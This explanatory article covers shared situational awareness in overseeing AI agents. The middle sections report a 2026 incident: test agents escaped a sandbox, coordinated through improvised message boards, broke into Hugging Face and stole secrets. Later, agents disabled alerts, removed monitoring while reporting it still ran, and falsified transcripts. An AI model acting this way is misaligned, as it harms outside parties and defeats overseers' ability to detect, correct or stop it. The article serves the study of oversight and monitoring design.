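# Shared situational awareness across AI agents, human overseers and operators

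## What shared situational awareness means

Situational awareness is a person's knowledge of what is present in a changing situation, what it means and what will probably happen next. Shared situational awareness is agreement on these things between people, or between people and machines, who depend on one another to act. The term comes from military flying. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, took it up in the 1980s and extended it from the cockpit to air traffic control, nuclear control rooms, operating theatres and command posts. It now also applies to work with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code shell or another agent. People can stop an agent in time only if someone with the authority to stop it knows what it is doing and what is likely to result.

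AI researchers also use "situational awareness" in a different sense, to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is answering a real user or being tested.

Overseeing an agent involves at least two human jobs, though one person may hold both. The operator runs the system and its work from moment to moment. The overseer has the duty and the authority to check, correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a "task layer", which contains the AI system and the people who work with it, and a surrounding "oversight layer", whose staff monitor the system against some benchmark and intervene when they see a risk. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist reads head scans with the help of an AI tool, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer watches for drift in the tool.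 Overseers need to recognise when to intervene and have the means to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving them the responsibility without the means creates an illusion of control. Some oversight is slow, as when a developer follows a system's results for weeks before retraining it, but an overseer must act quickly to halt a single action before it does harm.

### Perception, comprehension, projection

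Suppose a company sets an agent to move 600,000 customer records from an old database to a new one overnight. The agent sends each record and then deletes the old copy, at 3,000 records a minute. At 01:40, after 480,000 records have arrived, the new database starts rejecting the rest. The agent keeps deleting because it was told to treat the reply "accepted" as proof of arrival. The reply only means that the record has joined a queue. At 02:00 the nightly backup will overwrite the previous night's backup, which is now the only place where every record still exists.

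Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) adopts, has three levels. Perception is taking in the relevant facts, here that the record count in the old database is falling while the count in the new one isn't changing. Comprehension is understanding what those facts mean for the task, here that records are disappearing instead of moving. Projection is predicting what will happen next, here that some 60,000 records will be permanently lost at 02:00. A person can fail at any level. Someone may see both counts but think the unchanging one is due to a slow display, or understand that records are disappearing but forget the backup. A trace, the linked record of every timed step in the agent's run, might contain all the evidence while nobody at the company has even perceived it, because nobody has opened the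 trace.

People do not move through the numbered levels in order. Nofi (2000), in *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness*, quotes the psychologist Barry McGuinness, who describes interlocking cycles with no fixed starting point. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *State-of-Science*, a review of the field, note that Endsley herself rejects the linear reading. For example, an operator who remembers the 02:00 backup will check the counts because of it, so a projection directs the perception.

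Endsley's method for measuring awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter runs the task in a simulator, stops it without warning, blanks the screens and questions the participants. At 01:50 the questions might be these:

- How many records does the new database hold?
- Does every record still exist in at least one of the two databases?
- What will the backup file contain after 02:00?

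The experimenter can score each level separately before the task resumes by comparing the answers with the simulator's data. This partly answers an old complaint that the concept is circular. Investigators infer from a bad decision that someone had lost awareness, then use that loss to explain the decision. Scoring awareness before the decision makes the explanation testable, because the score might not predict the decision.

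Researchers disagree about how well such scores predict performance. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where awareness predicted performance. Critics object that she included only positive, statistically significant correlations, which nearly guarantees the result. The method also needs a simulator, since nobody can freeze a real database at 01:50. Researchers can instead ask people to rate their own awareness, but people often can't tell what they have missed.

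### One screen, two readings

The discussion so far concerns one person's awareness. When several people work together, researchers distinguish team awareness from shared awareness, and both from the display people look at.

Team awareness is the degree to which each member knows what that member's own job requires. In the example, the operator needs to know the length of the queue and the state of both databases. The overseer needs to know whether to let the job continue and, if not, how to hold the backup. The National Academies stress that, under this definition, information held by one member does not help if the member who needs it doesn't have it.

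Shared awareness is narrower, covering only the facts and forecasts that two or more jobs depend on. It is high when the people in those jobs hold the same view of them. The operator and overseer both need to know whether any record is in danger and when the backup starts, but the overseer doesn't need to know the queue length. If both wrongly believe that all is well, their awareness is fully shared, but they will still lose the 60,000 records. A useful test therefore has to score accuracy as well as agreement.

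Nofi, who wrote for a US defence research project on dispersed teams, places shared situational awareness in people's minds. In his account, it combines the parts of each member's awareness that overlap and that the mission depends on. Soldiers and officials have often equated it with a "common operational picture", a single display of relevant information, such as the positions of troops and the state of bridges and roads, that more than one headquarters uses. Nofi collected examples of this, including two generals who told the Senate in 1998 that shared situational awareness "translates to a clear and accurate, common, relevant picture of the battlespace", one that would show its users where they, their friends and the enemy are. Nofi says a commander also needs to know about plans, supplies, command structure and much else.

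At 01:50 on the night shift, the operator and the overseer are looking at the same screen, which shows "Moved: 510,000 of 600,000. Errors: 0. Status: running." The operator set up the job and knows that "moved" counts deletions from the old database. The overseer takes the word in its ordinary sense and believes that 510,000 records are safe in the new database, which actually holds 480,000. Both have read the number correctly, so they agree at the level of perception but differ at the level of comprehension. If someone suggested letting the backup run as usual, the overseer would see no reason to object, while the operator might want to check the new database first. Neither has a reason to mention the word "moved", because each assumes the other reads it the same way.

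Such gaps arise most easily in teams that form quickly. According to the National Academies, members of these teams work in different places, come and go with their shifts, use different vocabularies and have not worked together long enough to know what their colleagues will assume. The National Academies recommend tailoring each display to its user's role, to avoid overloading people with data, and adding a view of what the same facts mean for other roles. For example, bad weather changes flight patterns for an air planner and the movement of supply vehicles for an army planner, and each should be able to turn the other's view on and off.

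### Awareness spread over people and machines

A rival school doubts that sharing is the right goal. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) argues that awareness belongs to the system as a whole, including its machines, and that the information its members hold must be compatible but need not be identical. The paper uses the example of a fire. A firefighter's handheld gas analyser shows that toxic fumes have passed a threshold. He reads the meter, concludes that he is in danger and pauses in the doorway on his way out. The incident commander sees him pause, infers that the whole crew is at risk and calls everyone back, without seeing the reading or discussing it with anyone. The analyser, the firefighter and the commander each held different information for a different purpose, but it was compatible enough for the crew to be called back.

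To show this at full scale, the researchers observed crews in a simulated frigate operations room at a Royal Navy training centre, with one observer listening to the radio traffic. From interviews with an expert, they drew up a network of 64 "knowledge objects", such as threat, range and radar, and marked which ones each phase of the work used. Twelve objects served as hubs, with five or more links each. Identifying targets used five of the twelve, engaging targets used ten, and intelligence mattered only in planning. Most of the information that the crew shared passed through two officers. Stanton and colleagues conclude that the links in such a network matter more than the nodes, and that it is more useful to know who holds a piece of knowledge than to hold it oneself. They add that forcing people to share more can do harm, because it delays action and brings up matters that the task does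 not need. The frigate study does not test that last claim, because it maps one kind of control room and does not compare crews that shared more with crews that shared less.

The two schools also disagree about whether a device such as a gas analyser can be aware of anything. Endsley places awareness in the mind. Stanton and colleagues attribute it to devices only in the sense that devices hold information relevant to the task, so this dispute is largely about the meaning of a word. Their objection to a fixed standard of truth is more substantial. A freeze test scores people against the simulator's data, but Stanton and colleagues argue in their review that experts often work well from a simplified, abstract picture that matches the data poorly, and that many tasks have no single right picture. They accept that the individual approach suits scripted work such as a pilot's pre-flight checks,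 and recommend choosing the model to fit the problem. They give Air France flight 447 as a problem that needs more than one model. Ice blocked the three tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not understand why it had done so or that the aircraft had stalled. A study of the pilots alone would find a failure of comprehension, while a study of the whole system would also find that the instruments had lost the airspeed and that the reason for the disconnection never reached the pilots.

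The views lead designers to different first steps. A designer who follows Endsley lists what each role must perceive, understand and foresee, then makes sure everyone sees the overlap in the same form. On the night shift, that would mean replacing "moved" on both screens with a count of records that exist in neither database. A designer who follows Stanton maps who holds what information and works on the connections. The overseer may not need a count, as long as an alarm reliably reaches her when the totals diverge and she knows whom to call. *Is it really better to share*, an article on the same distributed model, describes this as "compatible" awareness, in which team members' views of a situation differ but fit together.

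The schools differ less in practice than in theory, since neither wants everybody to see everything. But the fire commander had seen many firefighters pause in doorways and knew what it meant, and the overseer of an agent lacks that experience. An agent in trouble may show no outward sign that a newcomer could read, and an overseer who acts on an alarm alone has to trust it. So some overlap in knowledge seems indispensable: that something is wrong, how much time remains, and what the stop command will do.

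### Knowing the task, the agent and the team

Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) extends her earlier scheme to teams that include AI, dividing what people need to know into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. Taskwork awareness covers the job itself, which in the example means the records and the backup. Agent awareness covers what the AI system is doing, how it reasons and how far to rely on it. Teamwork awareness covers who does what, including who may hold the backup and whether the agent's instructions leave the checking to a human. The overseer on the night shift knows the task well but lacks agent awareness, because she does not know that this agent counts a deletion as a success.

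Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, points to another distinction in Endsley's paper, between transparency and explainability. Transparency gives people access to the system's state while it works, and explainability helps them build up an idea afterwards of how it behaves. A live count from the new database would have shown the overseer at 01:50 that something was wrong, and an explanation of how the agent counts, given after some earlier run, would have shown her where to look. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two a display should favour.

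Agents can also disagree with one another. In Hildebrandt's design for a simulated air traffic control room, one software agent may calculate that two aircraft will come into conflict in four minutes while another forecasts that the conflict will resolve itself. A supervising agent would detect and reconcile the contradiction before passing anything to the controller, and would include a signal of how confident the system is. Hildebrandt concedes that if all the agents run on the same underlying model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement proves little. He rated possible designs on what each could do in principle, not in a trial with working controllers.

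The National Academies suggest that an AI system may also have to track the state of its human teammates, as well as its own performance and limits so that it can call for help. They call the second ability "AI self-awareness" and add in a footnote that the phrase does not imply any form of consciousness. An agent with a modest version of this ability would have compared its tally with the new database and stopped at 01:41.

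### Whether there is time

An overseer may come to understand everything and still be too late. A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* reports, set five conditions for meaningful human control of an AI system. The human must have freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, enough understanding of the situation, the ability to predict what the system will do, and time to engage with it and change its behaviour. Understanding and prediction are Endsley's upper levels under other names. Time is a separate requirement, and it can be written as a sum:

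detection + notification + understanding + decision + effect < intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the harm to be prevented. On the night shift it opens at 01:40, when the new database's count stops rising, and closes 20 minutes later, at 02:00, when the backup begins. An automatic check compares the two databases every five minutes, so in the worst case it detects the fault at 01:45. The alert takes 3 minutes to reach the overseer. She spends 8 minutes working out what it means, most of them on the word "moved", and 2 more deciding to hold the backup. The hold takes 4 minutes to go through. Together these steps take 5 + 3 + 8 + 2 + 4 = 22 minutes, so the hold takes effect at 02:02, two minutes after the backup begins.

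Several changes would rescue the records, but not every improvement is large enough.

| Change | Response time | Against a window of 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 minutes | 2 minutes late |
| Compare the databases every minute (detection 5 → 1) | 18 minutes | 2 minutes to spare |
| Send the alert straight to her phone (notification 3 → 1) | 20 minutes | no margin: fails |
| State in the alert that records are missing from both databases (understanding 8 → 4) | 18 minutes | 2 minutes to spare |
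| Agree beforehand to hold the backup on any such alert (decision 2 → 0) | 20 minutes | no margin: fails |
| Give her a switch that acts at once (effect 4 → 1) | 19 minutes | 1 minute to spare |

Neither the faster alert nor the standing agreement is enough alone, but together they allow a response within the available time, at 18 minutes. The company could also leave people's roles unchanged and keep each backup file for one extra night, which would give the overseer more than 24 hours to act and require some extra disk space.

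In the original arrangement, the check runs every five minutes, so a fault that begins at a random moment goes undetected for up to five minutes, and the whole response takes 17 to 22 minutes. The worst case is 22 minutes, but with the same 20-minute window the overseer would respond in time about three times in five, so a company could get through several such nights and conclude that its oversight works.

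Hand-overs add time because the second person repeats steps the first has already taken. Suppose the alert goes to the operator, who takes 8 minutes to understand it and 3 to reach the overseer, who then needs 8 minutes of her own. The total rises to 33 minutes. If the two already share an understanding of what the agent does, her 8 minutes may shrink to 2 and the total to 27, which is still too slow. Letting the operator hold the backup himself removes the hand-over and brings the total back to 22 minutes, at which point one of the easier fixes can make the response fast enough.

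No arrangement of this kind works when an agent can do its damage in a few seconds, because a person has no time to read a message, let alone understand it. The National Academies accept this for what they call "on-the-loop" operations, in which nobody expects people to step in before an error occurs, though they may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves later. To prevent the first error, people have to act before the run begins, for instance by denying the agent permission to delete anything until a separate check has found the record in its new location.

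## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: warning signs that were not put together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a table that times events to the minute, from which readers can work out what each team knew and how long it still had to act. OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the breach, first in late May, about six weeks earlier, but each time some of what they had seen did not reach anyone else.

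The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the most a model could do, and ran the test inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no open access to the internet. The agents could access Artifactory, an internal store from which they installed software packages. The agents that broke in ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for other ways to pass, and came across one another.

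For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should all have been working alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers warn that a small part of the traffic is missing from their data and that they had to rely on AI agents, which often made mistakes, for much of the reading, so the figures are approximate.

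### Three sightings before the breach

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file missing from its environment and left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May they were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

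The team had noticed two things that later mattered a great deal: a note asking for a missing file, and an agent on the internet against the rules. OpenAI does not say how the team interpreted them or whom it told. Taken alone, the note looks harmless, and the internet access looks like the result of a badly configured sandbox. Together they suggest that agents can learn from one another how to get out. If so, blocking one agent does little to stop the next. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, the leaders who handled the response in July did not know the board existed.

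A second group came closer. On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines on a network to see which ones answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

These responders had noticed the activity and knew where it came from, so they understood much of the situation. But they didn't know that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before, and found evidence of it only on 5 July. They also apparently didn't anticipate what the agents might do next. Knowing that the port sweep came from a hacking test may have made the alert less alarming, since responders could take the sweep as a normal part of the test rather than a sign of an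 intruder. This is a guess, because OpenAI reports the advice but not the reasons for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from any OpenAI employee. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff misjudged the danger, lacked the authority to stop a run or were following a rule that left evaluations alone.

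Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. Monitoring raised an alert the next day, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50 (all times are UTC). They found an unauthorised user account and altered settings, signs that somebody had taken administrator-level control. They took the server offline, kept its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

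The response was quick and competent as a server repair. But OpenAI concedes that the board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". One team had seen the board in May and the on-call responders had identified it in June, but this knowledge had not reached the people who decided on 7 July that testing could continue.

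The gap in comprehension led to a gap in projection. People who believe they have a flawed server expect a patch to end the problem, while people who believe their agents are pooling discoveries to get out of a sandbox expect the agents to look for another flaw. The rebuild also wiped the message board, which removed the best evidence of this pooling from the live system. OpenAI pieced together another reason to expect a new attempt only afterwards. It had trained the research model while the board and the route to the internet were in use, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the finding that models in one training run sometimes earned rewards for using tools they were not supposed to use. Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July and had a new board by 16:01.

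The table shows the time from each event to 04:38 on 11 July, when agents first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's production machines.

| Date and time | Event | Who at OpenAI knew | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents use the first board and reach the internet | One internal team | 6½ weeks |
| 27 June | Alert about the port sweep | On-call responders | 2 weeks |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Security incident opened after the outage | Responders and their leaders | 5 days 9 hours |
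| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain internet access | Nobody, as far as the chronology shows | 3 days 4½ hours |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new board | Nobody, as far as the chronology shows | 2 days 12½ hours |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share 14 working Hugging Face credentials | Nobody, as far as the chronology shows | 19 hours |

The overseer in the database example had too few minutes to respond, but OpenAI had weeks. Even a response to the June alert that took several days would have been fast enough if it had ended in a decision to stop. After 7 July, the problem was instead that no alert about the agents reached anyone until 19 July. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

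### Two companies investigate one incident

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a detection system in which a language model separates real signals from daily noise in security telemetry, the data that the company's machines send out about their own activity. The system flagged the compromise because several signals fitted together, though no single one was enough to reveal the intruders. OpenAI's staff had not managed to put their own three sightings together in this way.

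Hugging Face's detection still came late. The company dates it to "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July or after, at least two days after the first secrets leaked on Saturday morning. Over that weekend, according to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's remedies include new alerting that pages a responder within minutes of a severe signal on any day of the week. Weekends may have mattered at OpenAI too, where the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, though the company says nothing about staffing.

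To contain the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses through which the agents had entered, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. To find out what the intruders had done, it first gave the logs to leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally have expected. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers some 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups between 9 and 13 July. The investigators recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside code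 sandbox and matched them with records from Hugging Face's own platform.

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew which credentials the agents had touched and which of their actions were decoys. It had also inferred that the agents ran on something like a security-research tool, which was close to the truth. But it did not know whose agents they were, so it could not predict whether they would return, and it could not ask their owner, who was still running them, to switch them off.

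OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It understood the facts in the announcement and saw itself as a possible victim. Nobody at either company yet had a reason to compare the intruders' traces with OpenAI's evaluation logs.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised a new alert, about unusual use of Artifactory's access credentials. Investigators took it seriously and linked it to ExploitGym, but had no indication that it concerned Hugging Face. They began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. By then the agents had done some of their worst damage inside OpenAI. At 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool's own sensors, and at 15:59 they took full control of an underlying machine.

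The connection emerged from a routine request on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach, and that its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the account with the outside service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail in the affair. Until this exchange, each company had evidence that meant little without the other's knowledge. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

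### Who must look, and who may stop a run

OpenAI now concedes that weaknesses in how its staff escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The remedies in its August documents cover what staff can see and what they must do about it.

The first is a common monitoring baseline. Every research environment is to record the same minimum information about user identities and permissions, network traffic, and changes to the systems that control the machines. OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines and "tripwires", decoys that no legitimate program should touch. If every environment provides the same signals, an investigator is more likely to notice that an odd event in a training run in May resembles one in an evaluation in June.

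The second is automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, in a "chain of thought", before they act. A monitoring model reads this text along with the agent's actions and looks for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or attempts to get around security. OpenAI already had such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

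The third is a set of deadlines. OpenAI's goal is for the monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when someone would have had to make a case for stopping the evaluation.

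These deadlines allow half an hour for the notification and half an hour for the decision, so the alert of 19 July would have led to a pause at 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets. The rule's effect on 27 June is less clear. The port sweep had taken place, so that alert was not false, but the responders had an innocent-sounding explanation for it. If staff called an alert false because "it's only the hacking test", they would let the same run continue.

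OpenAI's plans for decision rights partly close this loophole. The company is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate whatever the explanation, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, which would cover the message board. It also promises to settle in advance which teams must take part, who may pause or end a run, who tells affected outside parties and who approves a restart. Someone responsible for approving restarts on 7 July might have asked the people who responded on 27 June what they had found.

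OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% of the computing power of the work being monitored, according to SecurityWeek. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters in August that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent. Whether a rule that favours pausing is practical depends on how often the monitors raise false alarms, and OpenAI published no false-alarm rate in August.

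### What agents write, to each other and about themselves

Messages between agents are hard to monitor because many of them are legitimate. OpenAI trains some models to divide work among several agents and gives them an official tool for doing so. OpenAI believes this training led to the models' habit of leaving notes for agents they don't know. Flagging every message would be useless, so a monitor has to consider which agents are communicating, through what channel and about what.

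A count of all unauthorised messages can also hide a worsening problem. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, while serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

A monitor that reads one agent's transcript at a time has a different weakness. One agent asks a question, another answers it, and a third uses the answer a day later in a separate run, so no single transcript contains the whole plan. METR found that within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages there. Someone looking at the board would almost certainly have noticed this, but someone reviewing the runs separately would have had to piece it together from 50 very long transcripts. METR estimates that by the afternoon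 of 11 July, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack on Hugging Face. A common picture is useful here only if it includes the channels between runs as well as the runs. OpenAI is also building a tool that lets responders halt all evaluations of one type, or all runs of one kind of agent, without first finding each run.

Transcripts are also limited as evidence because agents can falsify them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. An overseer therefore needs at least one record that the agent can't alter. Hugging Face had such a record in its own platform logs, and could check the agents' account of an action against what its machines had recorded. These records need protection too, as the theft of the monitoring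 tool's credentials on 19 July shows.

### A day's warning, in a replay

OpenAI wrote in August that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. It gave more precise figures on 29 October. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors in place. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

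The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. METR's August investigation did not validate it either, because OpenAI's planned remedies were outside its scope.

The replay also tests the monitors on a case that OpenAI had already studied. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve the monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. If the system in the replay included any of that tuning, the tuning partly explains its success. The result would still show that an automated monitor could detect the signs in this incident, but it would be weaker evidence about agents that misbehave in new ways.

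It is also unclear which event the "more than 30 hours" is counted from. OpenAI's table puts the first internet access after the rebuild at 00:06 on 8 July, some 76 hours before the first secrets left Hugging Face, which is far longer than the figure suggests. The figure fits better with the night of 9 July, when, by OpenAI's account, an agent broke out of its virtual machine and then reached the internet. But the same table shows that at 08:30 that morning agents had already run code inside an application that another company's customer had put online. If this reading is right, the alert would have come about 14 hours after the first intrusion into an outsider's system. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, that responders could have stepped in "well before our models were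 able to access external services".

Even with generous timing, the replay covers only detection and notification, the first two terms of the response time. OpenAI's staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July and investigated both. But they had no shared understanding of what the alerts had in common, and no one had both that understanding and the authority to keep the evaluations closed. The replay also doesn't test how a tired engineer would decide, within half an hour, whether to stop an expensive experiment. A better test would page real staff without warning about a mix of serious and harmless cases, and record what they did.

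### September and October 2026

A real case followed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model in training got out of a restricted environment and onto the live internet. According to figures OpenAI published on 29 October, its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. These figures also come from the company, but this time nobody had the benefit of hindsight. The response was much faster than in July, when the agents had been on the internet for eleven days before an alert led anyone to stop them.

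Stopping the model seems to have gone less smoothly. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) ends with "its kill switch failed". If the switch did fail, the delay was now in stopping the model, whereas earlier it had been in detecting the escape.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months. Its headline links the pause to agents that had probed government websites, while OpenAI's incident report, as cited by TechSpot, links it to the escape of 20 September.

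By the end of October the monitoring had several layers. According to Diario TI, lightweight classifiers first scan the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. They pass on what they flag, along with a random 5% of the traffic they cleared, in case they missed something new. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. An investigating agent can go through the full history, and for sensitive work a further automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to call a person. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* adds that the system can automatically stop affected work in critical cases, a feature OpenAI was still planning in August. The same article reports that METR and Redwood Research found a number of weaknesses in a three-week outside test of the company's security.

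In October there was also a problem that faster paging doesn't address. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened the system that is supposed to flag their misbehaviour. The company said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation". *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре* (The Geek, 2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the Financial Times, adds that one agent switched off the automatic alerts to OpenAI's staff. A few days later, another removed monitoring and told the staff it was still running. Both had considered whether to keep the controls and had read ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Anyone who relied on the second agent's message could have learned that it was false only by checking the monitoring system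 directly.

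## OpenTelemetry: recording the work of several agents in one trace

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised that every research environment would record the same minimum information. Companies that want a common record of this kind usually choose OpenTelemetry, an open standard, with accompanying free software, for how programs report their activity. It grew out of two earlier projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, and in May 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) gave it "graduated" status, which marks a project as mature. *OpenTelemetry graduation sets stage for AI observability* (2026) describes it as the default way for modern applications to send out telemetry.

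A common format matters most when the parts of a system come from different makers. An online shop might build its agents with one company's framework, rent its models from another company and buy its dashboards from a third. All three must use the same names for the same things, or the dashboards will misread what the agents send.

### Metrics, logs, traces and spans

O'Reilly's *The State of Modern Observability* calls each form of telemetry a "signal". A metric is a number measured repeatedly over time, such as the refunds a shop pays per hour. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* includes metrics for how long a model call takes and how soon the first piece of the answer arrives. Metrics take little storage and make it easy to see that something has changed, but they don't show which customer's refund went wrong. A log is a dated entry about a single event,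 such as "refund accepted, 14:02:16". A trace joins up everything done in one run. Each step is a span, which has a name, a start time, an end time and a set of labelled facts called attributes.

When a run starts, the software generates a random trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, and every span in the run carries it. Each span also has its own random identifier of 16 digits and stores the identifier of the span that called it, known as its parent. When one agent hands work to another, the software around the first agent sends the trace identifier and its current span identifier with the request, usually in a line named `traceparent`. The software around the second agent copies the trace identifier and stores the caller's span as the parent of its own first span. A monitoring program can then collect the spans in any order and rebuild the tree from the parent links.

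Ordinary code around the language models does the recording. Every component has to pass on the numbers that identify the trace. If one drops them, the next agent starts a new trace, and a reader sees two unrelated runs.

### Agreed names for what agents do

The identifiers show which step led to which, but not what kind of step each was. OpenTelemetry records that with "semantic conventions", which are lists of agreed names. A working group for generative AI formed in early 2024, after several makers of monitoring tools had invented their own names. According to Greptime's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* (2026), version 1.37 reworked the format for chat histories, and versions up to 1.41 added evaluation results, tool details, document retrieval and workflows.

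*OpenTelemetry News* (Datadog, 2026) reports that version 1.42, in June 2026, moved all the AI conventions to a separate repository so that the working group could change them without waiting for the main release. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) notes that by 21 August the new repository had no official release and still labelled the conventions "Development". A company that adopts them today is therefore adopting a draft and should record which version it uses.

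The draft has names for creating an agent, invoking one, planning, running a workflow, calling a model ("chat") and executing a tool. It also covers the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools, and specifies how to pass the trace identifier across that connection. The table shows what the span for an agent's work should contain, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

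| When the software records it | What it records |
|---|---|
| Always | The kind of operation; the model's provider |
| Where it applies or is available | The agent's name, identifier and version; the conversation; the data source; the model requested; the type of any error |
| Recommended | The number of tokens (pieces of text) read and written; the reason the model stopped; settings such as temperature |
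| Only on request | The messages sent to the model; its replies; its standing instructions; the tools available to it |

The conventions also treat the arguments and result of a tool call as content, so software records them only on request. With the default settings, someone investigating a payment can see from a trace that an agent called the refund tool at 14:02 and that the call succeeded, but not how much money the agent requested.

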